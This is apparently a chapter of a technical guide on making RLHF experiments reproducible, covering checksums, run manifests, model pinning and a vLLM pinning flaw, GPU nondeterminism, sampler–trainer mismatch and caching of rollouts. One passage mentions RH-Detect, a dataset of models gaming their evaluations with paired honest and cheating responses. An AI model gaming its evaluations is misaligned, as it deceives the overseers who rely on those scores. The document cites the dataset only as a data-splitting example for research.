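SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a checksum of 64 hexadecimal digits. The checksum of a file that contains only the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and adding a line break after the word changes this to 5891b5b5. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 checksum, so a researcher can treat files whose checksums match as identical byte for byte.

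A matching checksum shows only that the file is the same one the checksum was computed from. If somebody swapped the preferred and rejected responses when they created a preference dataset, every later copy would still match the checksum despite the wrong labels. The data can also be correct but unsuitable. In the audit of misleading models in ICLR Blogposts, the code shortened the stories after loading them, so a checksum of the story file would have matched in every run. A match also doesn't show who made the file. If a website publishes a checksum next to the download, an attacker who replaces the file can replace the checksum too. A checksum is more useful when the team computes it after inspecting the file and stores it separately.

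A checksum can also change when nothing important has. Saving the same weights in two files instead of one changes the checksums but not the model. Cochran lost one record when the machine stopped while writing it, and tried to generate it again. The program blocked the attempt because the SHA-256 hash of the run's configuration no longer matched the original. The configuration had gained an optional field, but no setting that affected the experiment had changed. Cochran reported that part of the study with 1,318 problems instead of 1,319, and defends blocking the attempt because a hash cannot show whether a change is cosmetic. Storing the full configuration next to its hash lets a researcher see which field changed and decide whether it matters.

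### A manifest for comparing two methods

A manifest is a file that lists every input to a run. Consider again the team that compares method A, which trains on an ensemble's mean reward $\mu$, with method B, which trains on $\mu - \lambda\sigma^2$. Method A is the same calculation with $\lambda = 0$, so one program can run both. The manifest could look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Value | Reason for recording it |
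|---|---|---|
| Code | Repository, commit 4f2a…, no uncommitted edits | The loss, the truncation rules and the reward calculation are all in the code |
| Software | Checksum of the lock file, container digest | A library update can change training |
| Hardware | Eight H100 GPUs, driver version, 16-bit precision | The container doesn't include it, and it can affect outputs |
| Starting policy and reference policy | Repository and commit for each | The KL penalty measures distance from the reference policy |
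| Tokenizer and template | Repository, commit, fixed date, checksum of 20 finished prompts | The same text must reach the model as the same tokens |
| Reward models | Repository and commit for each of the five, offset added to the scores | The mean and the variance depend on all five, and the offset decides how harsh the fixed score for unfinished responses is |
| Training prompts | Dataset commit, checksum of the ordered list of identifiers | Filtering and shuffling happen after loading |
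| Evaluation | Checksums of the prompts and reference responses | A change to the reference responses changes the win rate |
| Training settings | β = 0.05, 53 tokens, temperature 0.7, learning rate, batch size | Each can change the score without any change of method |
| Tuning | 12 trials for each method | Unequal effort favours one method |
| Seeds | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Both methods should get the same number of runs, and nobody should pick the best ones |
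| Judge | Dated model name, checksum of its prompt, dates of the calls | The provider may change the model |
| Method | λ = 0 for A, λ = 0.1 for B | This is the difference under test |

A list like this helps only if a program compares it with what the computer has actually loaded. Before training starts, the program should do the following, and stop if any step fails:

1. Download every repository by its full commit hash, then switch off access to Hugging Face so that nothing else can load during the run.
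2. Compare the commit that the loader found, and the SHA-256 checksum of each file, with the manifest.
3. Check that the code is at the recorded commit, and save a list of any files that differ from it.
4. Format and tokenize the 20 test prompts and compare the result with the stored checksum.
5. Score ten stored responses with each reward model and compare the scores with earlier ones, allowing a small numerical difference.
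6. Compare the manifests of A and B field by field. Only λ may differ, unless the team has listed another field as an intended difference, such as a learning rate that it tuned separately for each method.

The fifth step catches mistakes that checksums miss. If the code reads a reward model's scores at the wrong token, the scores will be wrong even though the model's files are intact, but they would no longer match the stored scores. The last step would have prevented the unfair comparison described earlier, in which one method could generate up to 53 tokens and the other up to 106. None of the steps would have caught a fault that affected both methods from the start, such as the DeepSpeed bug.

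Cochran's study ran four models on two benchmarks and saved a separate manifest for each of the eight combinations. Each manifest lists the commit of the experiment's code, the model commit that the program actually loaded, the GPU, the CUDA and PyTorch versions, and the installed packages. The loaded model commit matched the requested one in all eight cases. The loaded commit is better evidence than the requested one, which shows only what the researcher intended to load.

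All eight manifests also contain a warning that the code folder differed from its commit, which could mean that someone had edited the experiment. Cochran recovered the folder's contents and found four extra analysis scripts that Git was not tracking, the oldest from before the first run. These scripts explain the warning if no tracked file had also changed, but the manifests don't show whether one had. The explanation also depends on the recovered files' timestamps. Saving a list of the differing files, which takes one command, would have settled the question.

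A well-documented replication cannot make up for missing records in the original study. Cochran repeated a 2026 study by Zhao, which came with no code and did not give the text of its system prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 50.5% of MATH-500 problems correctly in Cochran's run and 39.4% in Zhao's. Cochran suggests that a different rule for finding the final answer in the text may have contributed to the gap, but nobody can check this without Zhao's code.

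### Pinned servers that loaded unpinned files

A researcher can specify the right commit and still get files from another one if the software applies the pin incompletely. This happened in vLLM, a program that runs language models efficiently and that many RLHF frameworks use to generate responses during training. Users pin a model in vLLM with the option `--revision`, and any program code that comes with the model with `--code-revision`. MITRE's *Artifact Pin Decay in vLLM allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code* (2026), the official record of the flaw CVE-2026-47155, explains that versions before 0.22.0 did not apply these options to every file. The following could still come from the default revision, usually the latest commit on "main":

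- Python code that the model's repository supplies and vLLM runs
- weights in GGUF, a file format common for compressed models
- image processors, which prepare pictures for the model
- extra weights for retrieval models
- weights or configuration files in subfolders of the same repository

Suppose a model has an unusual architecture, so its repository includes the Python code that runs it. A team pins the repository to a commit and generates responses for method A. The owner then changes how the code on "main" handles long prompts, and the team restarts the server with the same command to generate responses for method B. An affected version of vLLM could load the weights from the pinned commit but the code from "main", so the two methods would run on different models even though their manifests agree. Comparing commit hashes would not reveal the problem, because the weights do come from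 the pinned commit, but comparing checksums of every loaded file would.

The flaw has a medium severity score in the record, 6.5 out of 10. An attack would be difficult, but it could seriously affect what the server runs. An assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated 23 June 2026 and attached to the record, lists no known exploitation. But an ordinary update by the model's owner can make an experiment go wrong in the same way. Many RLHF experiments were probably safe, because a text-only model in the usual format, with its files in the top folder and no code of its own, uses none of the files on the list.

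GitLab's developer advisory, *CVE-2026-47155* (2026), lists the fix as upgrading to version 0.22.0 or later. Cochran's study used 0.28.0, which includes the fix. For older experiments, it is hard to say when the problem began. OSV's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists versions back to 0.1.0 as affected and the commit that introduced the flaw as unknown. A team that upgrades halfway through a comparison should rerun both methods, because the upgrade changes much more than this behaviour.

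A further protection is to download the complete repository at one commit, check it, and start vLLM from the local folder without internet access. If a file is missing, vLLM then stops with an error instead of fetching a newer copy.

### Weights and code that drift apart

Developers often keep a model's training code on GitHub and its weights on Hugging Face. The two repositories have separate histories, so a commit hash from one doesn't identify the state of the other. To study how closely activity on the two sites matches, Ajibode and colleagues collected 904 language models, nearly all with at least 10,000 downloads, and grouped them into 325 families, each with one GitHub repository. Together the models had about 17,000 commits on Hugging Face and 140,000 on GitHub.

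They sorted the families into eight patterns of activity. The most common, which they call disperse, covers 39.4% of families. In this pattern, the periods of activity overlap little and lie far apart, and often one repository is inactive while work continues on the other. When there was activity on GitHub, corresponding activity followed on Hugging Face after 15.82 days on average. Commits on GitHub more often concern code quality, performance and dependencies, while those on Hugging Face more often concern descriptions, data handling and the setup for running the model.

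These figures measure when commits happened, not whether a particular fix reached the other site. In one of the study's examples, the licence and chat template of Magicoder-DS-6.7B changed on Hugging Face in March 2024, and the most recent GitHub commit, almost eight months later, was an unrelated citation update. A stronger example of repositories being out of sync is an Indonesian language model. Its GitHub repository received a new training script, corrected model names and a change of base model in the summer of 2020, but its Hugging Face repository did not change for three months and then received only some of the updates. Someone who trained with the GitHub code and compared the result with the published weights could easily have been comparing two different training recipes.

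The study supports pinning both the code and the weights repositories, but the two pins do not show that the pinned code produced the pinned weights. Only the publisher can establish that, by recording the code commit next to the weights. Ajibode and colleagues recommend that publishers make this a rule.

Schwarz's study is an example of a missing link between two sets of weights. Its main experiments measure how well a model's internal activity separates harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic. A smaller experiment compares the original 16-bit version of Qwen 2.5 32B with a compressed four-bit version to test whether compression (quantization) affects detection. Schwarz measured the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. On unmodified requests, this chance was 0.824 with the original model and 0.828 with the compressed one. Inserting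 spaces between the letters lowered the values to 0.732 and 0.751.

Schwarz had checksums for the four-bit file, so a reader can tell which file the experiment used. But nobody could confirm that its maker had started from the same revision of the weights as the 16-bit model. The gap of 0.019 between the two versions could come from quantization or from a different starting model, so Schwarz declines to attribute it to quantization alone. A record of the source revision would not have been enough, because the two versions also ran in different software. To isolate the effect of quantization, a researcher would have to quantize the pinned 16-bit weights, record the conversion tool's commit and run both versions in the same program. The main results do not depend on this comparison, so the uncertainty affects only a side finding. If an RLHF team quantized the policy for one method and not for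 the other, the same uncertainty would undermine the main result.

### Hosted models without revisions

When a model runs only on its provider's computers, users have no files to check. The best available pin is a dated model name, if the provider offers one, and users have to trust that the model behind that name stays the same. Providers also retire old versions, and then nobody outside the provider can rerun the calls.

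Schwarz used a hosted OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-sol, to check the labels that a person had assigned to 900 requests. The service returned the model's name without a date, so, as Schwarz notes, the calls can't be repeated exactly. This does limited harm because the model only checked the labels. It agreed with 94.2% of them, and removing the pairs where it contradicted a label changed the detectors' ranking scores by at most 0.023. In an RLHF comparison, the judge model often supplies the main result, so an unnoticed update could do much more harm.

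The risk is greatest if the provider updates the judge after it scores method A's responses but before it scores method B's. A team can prevent this by judging both sets of responses in the same session and in mixed order, so an update is likely to affect both methods about equally. It can also send the judge the same 100 old comparisons at the start and end of the session. If the judge's verdicts differ more often than they do when the comparisons are repeated immediately, the provider has probably changed something.

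The team should save the full text of each request and reply, with the date and the model name that the service returned. Others can then recalculate the win rates and check individual verdicts for mistakes. They still cannot learn how the same judge would have scored a third method, so a team that expects to add methods later is better off using an open model as the judge and pinning it by commit hash.

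## Why does the same seed not always give the same generation?

A seed fixes the random numbers that a program uses to pick tokens, but not the probabilities of those tokens. The model computes those probabilities, and the results can vary slightly with the batch size, the GPU and the software. A slight difference is sometimes enough to change which token is picked. A team can therefore pin every file in its manifest, set the same seed and still get different responses.

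### What a rollout seed fixes

A rollout is a response that the policy generates during training. For each token, the model computes a score called a logit for every entry in its vocabulary, and the sampler turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. The sampler then draws a random number between 0 and 1 to choose a token. Suppose "know" has a probability of 0.5000, "have" has the rest, and the sampler picks "know" whenever the random number is below the probability of "know". With a fixed seed the number is 0.4998 every time, so the sampler picks "know". If another run computes the probability of "know" as 0.4996, the same random number selects "have".

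At temperature 0, known as greedy decoding, the sampler always takes the token with the highest logit. It draws no random number, so the seed has no effect. A small change in the logits can still reverse the order of the top two tokens, so responses can differ even though many researchers expect them to be identical.

Above temperature 0, the same seed may not even give a response the same random numbers each time. If all requests in a batch share one random number generator, the numbers a request gets depend on which other requests the server is handling.

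### Rounding and near-ties

Most language models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant decimal digits. The next number after 1 in this format is 1.0078125. The computer rounds each result to a number it can store, so the order of addition can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078125. If it starts with 1, each of the other numbers is too small to change the total, and the result is 1.

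A logit is a sum of thousands of products. In the invented example below, each logit has only three terms, and the exact totals are 1.0043 for "know" and 1.0044 for "have".

| Order of addition | "know": 0.0016, 0.0027, 1 | "have": 1, 0.0027, 0.0017 | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 1.0078125 | 1 | "know" |
| Right to left | 1 | 1.0078125 | "have" |

GPUs usually add in a more precise format and round to BF16 afterwards, so a single sum rarely has an error this large. But a model has dozens of layers, and each one passes its rounding errors to the next. Yuan and colleagues report a real case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The model then continues from a different word, so every later probability can change too.

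Near-ties are rare at any one position but common over a whole response. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the top two logits at 2.6 million positions. The gap was below 0.1 at about 1% of them. Moving from one type of GPU to another typically changed the gap by 0.063 in BF16. The gap is smaller than that at roughly 0.6% of positions, and half of the changes favour the token that was already ahead, so about 0.3% of tokens should flip. For a response of 500 tokens, the chance of at least one flip is then

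$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^{500} \approx 0.78$$

This rough estimate fits the measurements. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four benchmarks, using three GPU types. For between 31% and 100% of problems, at least one GPU type produced a different greedy response.

### Batch size and server load

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that the random order in which a GPU's threads finish plays no part in the usual forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into logits. A common explanation for varying outputs is that the threads add their results in that order. The article quotes this explanation from the paper by Yuan and colleagues and offers a different one.

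The random order in which GPU threads finish affects the result only when each thread adds to the same number as soon as it finishes, an operation called an atomic add. A typical forward pass contains no atomic adds, because developers have found other ways to keep the GPU busy. In a short test that supports this, a GPU multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times and gave exactly the same result every time.

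The result changes when the batch size changes. An inference server processes many users' requests together, and its kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, divide the work differently for small and large batches. This changes the order in which numbers are added for each request. The server would give the same responses if it received the same requests in the same batches, but its load varies from moment to moment, and a user can't control it.

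To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab prompted Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different responses of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab used kernels whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

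RLHF training has the same problem even when the team has the server to itself. Rollouts end at different lengths, so the batch shrinks as they finish. If one ends a few tokens earlier than in a previous run, the batch size changes for those still in progress. Cooper and colleagues found that up to 25% of greedy responses differed between runs with different seeds on the same GPU. A seed cannot directly change a greedy choice, so the researchers attribute the differences to batch composition.

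### How batch-invariant kernels work

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Most operations in a language model treat each number separately and need no change. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three that add up many numbers:

- Normalisation rescales the vector for each token by its average size. The usual kernel gives each vector to one GPU core. With a small batch some cores have no work, so a fast kernel splits each vector between several cores and combines their partial sums, which changes the order. The batch-invariant version always keeps a vector on one core and accepts that some cores stay idle.
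- Matrix multiplication has the same problem with small batches, and fast libraries also switch to different hardware instructions, which may add in a different order internally. The batch-invariant version uses one configuration for every batch size. It was about 20% slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library.
- Attention combines information from all earlier tokens in a text. A fast kernel may divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250, or into a different number of parts if the GPU is busier. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts instead of their number, for example three parts of 256 and one of 232.

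Attention has a further difficulty, because a server may process a prompt all at once or in pieces, and it stores intermediate results for tokens it has already processed. The thousandth token must get the same result whether the server processes the first 999 alongside it or uses their stored results. The new kernel therefore arranges old and new tokens in one consistent layout before adding.

In a test with 1,000 short responses from an 8-billion-parameter model, the standard server took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42.

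### GPU type, GPU count and precision

Batch-invariant kernels solve the problem on one type of GPU. Different GPU types can still add numbers in different orders, and NVIDIA does not document exactly how its matrix hardware rounds. Tensor parallelism splits each matrix multiplication between several GPUs, which add their partial results at the end, so changing the number of GPUs also changes how the sum is grouped.

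Yuan and colleagues measured these effects together in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025). They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks with greedy decoding. Each model ran in 12 configurations, which combined two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They ran every configuration in BF16, in FP16 (also 16-bit, but with three more bits of precision) and in 32-bit FP32.

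The table gives their results for AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. The accuracy columns show the standard deviation across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. The length columns show the standard deviation in tokens, averaged over the problems.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
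| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models reason at length before they answer, so an early flip can affect thousands of later tokens. The paper's abstract describes the largest effect as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which understates it. With a standard deviation of 9.15 points over 12 values, the best and worst configurations must differ by at least six of the 30 problems, or 20 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points, although more than 90% of its responses diverged at some point.

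Random sampling makes results more reproducible if researchers average over enough responses. When Yuan and colleagues sampled each AIME problem 16 times in BF16, the first model's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.72 points across six configurations. With 64 samples, the standard deviation fell to 0.37 points. FP32 was no steadier with 64 samples, at 0.74 points, so ordinary sampling variation probably accounted for most of the remaining spread.

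Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling many times and reporting error bars, or using FP32 for a single greedy run. FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16, so they developed LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits and converts each layer to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of responses diverged.

LayerCast makes rounding errors smaller but does not keep the order of addition constant, so flips become rare but still happen. Cooper and colleagues found that ten times more precision gives only about ten times fewer flips. In their tests, LayerCast left differences between GPU types in five of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, affecting up to 0.51% of problems. Their own method, ReproFuse, computes in 32 bits and adds in the same order on every GPU type. It was 1.2 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast and left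 a difference in one problem, which they traced to an attention kernel they had not replaced.

They also found a difference unrelated to hardware. Some of their test series ran past midnight, which changed the date in Llama 3.2's chat template. This alone made up to 37.6% of problems appear to diverge between GPUs, until they used a fixed date.

### Deterministic inference with a seed for each request

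SGLang, one of the main programs for serving open models, added a deterministic mode soon after the post from Thinking Machines Lab. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), by LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, explains that the mode uses batch-invariant kernels and changes how the server divides long prompts. Suppose two 6,000-token prompts arrive, the server reads up to 8,192 tokens at a time, and the attention kernel works in parts of 2,048. By default, the server would read the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, which cuts the second prompt's second part after 144 tokens. In deterministic mode, it cuts only at multiples of 2,048, so the parts stay the same whatever the other prompt's length.

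For sampling above temperature 0, each request can have its own seed. The server uses the seed to compute a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary, and then chooses the token with the largest value of

$$\frac{z_i}{T} - \log(-\log u_i)$$

The added term is called Gumbel noise. With random $u_i$, this rule selects each token with exactly its probability $p_i$, so the responses are as varied as with ordinary sampling. Because the noise comes from the request's own seed, other requests in the batch cannot affect it. The logits must still be identical, because a small difference can change which of two nearly equal sums is larger, as it can with greedy decoding.

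A team that samples several responses to one prompt has to give each a different seed, or they will all be the same. It could compute each seed from the run's main seed, the training step, the prompt's identifier and the response's number.

LMSYS tested the deterministic mode with Qwen3-8B by sending the same prompts in differently composed batches, 50 times per test. The normal mode gave up to 18 different responses to one prompt, while the deterministic mode always gave only one. With the two faster attention libraries, deterministic mode took 24% to 46% longer, or 34.35% on average. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and for experiments that must be reproducible.

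At its release, the mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, and with tensor parallelism it was reliable on at most two GPUs. The similar mode in vLLM now covers more cases. The vLLM documentation page *Batch Invariance* lists several mixture-of-experts models among those tested and describes a fixed order of addition across GPUs. The mode is still in beta, and a team must set `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` to turn it on.

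### Settings for the training side

Deterministic rollouts alone don't make a training run repeatable. After generation, the training engine computes gradients and updates the weights, and if the new weights differ in a single bit, later rollouts can diverge. Random thread order can cause such a difference, because the backward pass, which computes the gradients, often uses atomic adds. Thinking Machines Lab names the backward pass of FlashAttention, a widely used attention library, as the one common operation in language models that uses them.

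The open framework *slime* connects SGLang to Megatron, NVIDIA's training library. Its sister project vime uses vLLM instead of SGLang. LMSYS gives the settings for repeatable runs in slime, and vLLM's *Reproducibility* gives nearly the same ones for vime:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `--sglang-enable-deterministic-inference` in slime, `--vllm-enable-deterministic-inference` in vime | Turns on batch-invariant kernels for the rollouts |
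| `--deterministic-mode` | Makes Megatron use deterministic operations |
| `NCCL_ALGO=Ring` | Makes the GPUs always combine their gradients by passing partial sums around a ring |
| `NVTE_ALLOW_NONDETERMINISTIC_ALGO=0` | Forbids nondeterministic methods in Transformer Engine, NVIDIA's library of model layers |
| `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8` | Gives cuBLAS a fixed set of working memory, because its results can otherwise depend on which memory an operation gets |
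| FlashAttention 2 in slime; FlashAttention 3 uninstalled in vime | Avoids a nondeterministic backward pass |
| `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`, listed for slime only | Stops the program with an error if a PyTorch operation has no deterministic version |

With these settings, two separate runs of Qwen3-8B in slime produced identical training curves. In preference-based RLHF, the reward model can also introduce variation. If it runs on a server with ordinary kernels, its scores can change with the batch size, as they did in the RewardBench case. The policy then gets different gradients even from identical rollouts.

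### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

RLHF frameworks generate rollouts with one engine, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another, such as Megatron. The engines load the same weights but use different kernels, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even if each engine gives identical results every time it runs.

This matters because on-policy training assumes that the policy being updated wrote the responses. The basic policy gradient is

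$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected reward and $\nabla$ its gradient with respect to the weights. The formula uses $\pi$ twice, once to draw the responses and once to compute the gradient. In practice the responses come from the sampler's version of the policy, $\pi_{\text{sampler}}$, and the gradient from the trainer's version, $\pi_{\text{trainer}}$. The training is therefore off-policy, meaning that it learns from responses written by a different policy.

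A standard correction is to weight each token by $\pi_{\text{trainer}}/\pi_{\text{sampler}}$. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.20 and the trainer gives it 0.25, the token appears four times for every five it would under the trainer, so each occurrence gets a weight of 1.25. The weight of a whole response is the product of its token weights. If the trainer's log-probability were higher by 0.001 at each of 2,000 tokens, the response would get a weight of about 7.4. Researchers usually cap such weights or discard the responses with the most extreme ones.

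*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect with VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. A 30-billion-parameter model was trained on maths problems with a simple algorithm that uses each batch once. With vLLM as the sampler, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, whereas with VeXact it kept rising and reached 0.753. The average difference between the engines was small, but in a related run with a smaller model, some tokens differed by nearly 1 in log-probability, which is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

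PPO and similar algorithms make the problem harder to notice. Many frameworks use the trainer to recompute the old policy's probability, which is the denominator of PPO's ratio. The ratio is then exactly 1 before the first update, but only because the calculation leaves out the probabilities from the engine that generated the response. In tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this approach eventually drove the reward to nearly zero. Using the engine's recorded probabilities avoided that collapse, but the reward still fell from about 0.9 to 0.4. Capping the importance weights and also discarding some responses came close to VeXact's result.

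Other experiments disagree about how much an exact match helps:

- Thinking Machines Lab also saw the reward collapse without a correction, but training went smoothly either with weighting or with an exact match.
- In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, a small model reached a higher reward over 100 steps when the engines matched exactly, but the run was 2.4 times slower.
- Jiang (2026), in *IsoExec*, matched the engines for a 35-billion-parameter model at an overhead of 25.3% per step and saw no meaningful gain in reward over 50 steps.

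Jiang's run may have been too short to show a collapse, since the one in the VeXact study began much later. But Jiang cites a report from the company Fireworks of a run that collapsed after about 20 steps, so the harm probably depends on the model and on how much its engines' results differ. All the experiments with a named task used maths problems. The mismatch arises before any reward is computed, so it affects preference-based RLHF too, but these results don't show how much damage it does there. In a comparison of two methods, one that encourages longer responses might become unstable only because the mismatch adds up over more tokens.

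Matching the arithmetic does not remove every difference between the two policies. Many frameworks generate new rollouts while the trainer is still updating the weights, so the responses come from slightly older weights. *Router Drift Control* (2026) points out that numerical consistency cannot fix this. The recorded probabilities can also be wrong. With top-p sampling, the sampler drops the least likely tokens and rescales the rest, so a token with an original probability of 0.20 may have been sampled with probability 0.21. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore calls for the sampler to report the distribution it actually drew from.

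### Paying for determinism or storing the outputs

A researcher can make generation deterministic, or generate once and save the responses. Deterministic generation is worthwhile when the training process itself has to be repeatable, for example to find out why a run collapsed at step 300. Generation is then slower in every run, and anyone who repeats the work usually needs the same type of GPU and the same software.

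When a study only needs existing responses, for example to test which uncertainty estimate best predicts their quality, storing them takes less compute than regenerating them. The summarisation runs by Huang and colleagues generated a million responses of at most 53 tokens. At four bytes per token, these take up about 212 megabytes, in a file that any machine can read. But the stored responses come from one policy, so a team that changes the training method still has to generate new ones.

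## What should be cached, and how is a cache kept valid?

A cache stores results so that a program can look them up instead of computing them again. An RLHF team should cache every generation its results depend on, along with the reference responses it compares those generations with. If the reward model's main network stays frozen, the team should also cache the reward-model features. Generations matter most because the team can't count on reproducing them exactly. Features take far more space, but the team can recompute them from the generations and a pinned model. Cached features and scores are valid only while every input to the original computation stays the same.

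### What a generation record holds

The text of a prompt and its response is enough for a reader, but not for a trainer or for someone who wants to know how the response came about. A full record has these fields:

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Prompt text after the template | Shows the exact input, including any date the template inserted |
| Token IDs of the prompt and response | The trainer computes probabilities and gradients for these tokens |
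| Response text | People, judges and reward models with other tokenizers need it |
| Log-probability of each generated token, and the engine that computed it | Importance weights compare it with the trainer's value |
| Policy repository and commit, or run and training step | Identifies the policy that wrote the response |
| Temperature, top-p and length limit | Define the distribution the sampler drew from |
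| Seed of the request | Lets someone try to generate the response again |
| Stop reason | Separates finished responses from ones the length limit cut off |
| Mask of the tokens the policy wrote | Keeps the trainer from treating a tool's output as the policy's own |

The cache should also include the stop reason, which is easy to overlook. Software usually drops the end marker when it turns tokens into text, so a finished summary can look the same as one that the length limit cut off at the end of a sentence. Huang and colleagues give unfinished responses a fixed score of −1, and nobody could apply that rule from the text alone.

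One commit may not identify the policy during training. If the framework updates the weights while the policy is still generating, a long response can begin under one version and end under the next. Dressage, a framework that Alibaba's Accio built on slime, therefore records weight versions along with log-probabilities and masks, according to *slime*'s repository page. For mixture-of-experts models, it also records the route each token took through the network.

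Reward scores and judge verdicts belong in separate files, linked to the generations by an identifier. The generation file then never has to change, and one checksum can cover it for the whole study.

A cache often holds several responses to the same prompt, so a random split can put the same prompt in both the training and test sets. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven public datasets of models that game their evaluations, 92,761 rows in all. Several of these datasets use one prompt for both an honest and a cheating response, so the paper hashes every prompt and keeps rows with the same hash in the same set. A team that trains a reward model on cached responses should split them the same way.

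### Why text is not enough

A tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, but a model can generate the same text with a different split. Suppose a policy generates "unhappy" as "un" and "happy", while the tokenizer splits it into "unh" and "appy". If the cache stores only text, the trainer will tokenize it again and compute the probability of two tokens that the policy never generated. Suppose the policy's own pair has a probability of 0.24 and the other pair 0.001. The importance weight would be 0.001/0.24, or about 0.004, and the word would have almost no effect on training, even though the model weights and the text were identical.

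vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes this problem in agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with the help of tools. An agent usually calls its model through an interface that takes and returns text. A rollout is then a chain of model calls and tool outputs, and the text may go back through the tokenizer at every link. NVIDIA's guide *openai compatible http server on policy correction* lists this as one of three reasons why the sampler and the trainer can assign different log-probabilities when rollouts run through such an interface.

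Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* proposes never re-encoding decoded tokens. The only condition this places on the chat template is that adding a tool's reply must leave everything before it unchanged. LMSYS (2026) calls the principle token-in-token-out and has built it into Miles, another framework based on slime. A team that uses vLLM can set `return_token_ids` to true in its requests to get the exact token IDs of the prompt and response.

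A cache needs the text as well as the token IDs. The same ID can stand for different words in different tokenizers, so the IDs can't be reliably decoded without the tokenizer's commit. The text also has to be retokenized for a reward model from another family.

### Replaying saved rollouts

Stored rollouts let a team give exactly the same input to two versions of the training code. slime's *Debugging* describes the options for this:

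- `--debug-rollout-only` starts the SGLang server but not the Megatron trainer.
- `--save-debug-rollout-data` writes each batch of rollouts to a numbered file.
- `--load-debug-rollout-data` reads those files, starts only the trainer and generates nothing.

The guide suggests them for testing whether changing how the training work is divided between GPUs affects the result. Automatic tests of slime's code include this kind of replay. According to vLLM's *Debugging*, vime has the same options. The *Debugging Guide* for AReaL, another RL framework, describes a similar procedure in which the user saves a generated batch and then tests a new algorithm on it as if it were ordinary supervised training.

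A comparison of two trainers could go as follows:

1. Generate one batch with the starting policy and save it with its rewards.
2. Load the same batch and the same starting weights in both trainers.
3. Compare the log-probability of every token. The policy and the reference policy are still the same model at this point, so the KL divergence should be exactly 0. slime recommends this check for the first training step.
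4. Compare the losses and then the gradients.
5. Make one update and compare the new weights.

This procedure would have exposed the DeepSpeed bug at the fourth step, because one trainer's gradient would have come from only one micro-batch. Without replay, the gradients could have differed because the rollouts did.

Replaying saved batches is a cleaner test of one update than of a long run. The original run's policy generated the second batch after its first update. If the trainer being tested makes a different first update, its policy no longer matches the one that generated that batch. A researcher who replays 300 saved batches with a new loss is training on another run's responses, so the result doesn't show how training with that loss would have gone if the policy had generated its own.

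### Publishing the outputs or only the code

Some researchers publish their generations, while others publish code and seeds and expect readers to make new ones. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) feeds a model its own output for 30 steps, inserts a piece of text along the way and tests whether this changes where the loop ends up. Kaplanski published the trajectories together with the code, configurations and reports.

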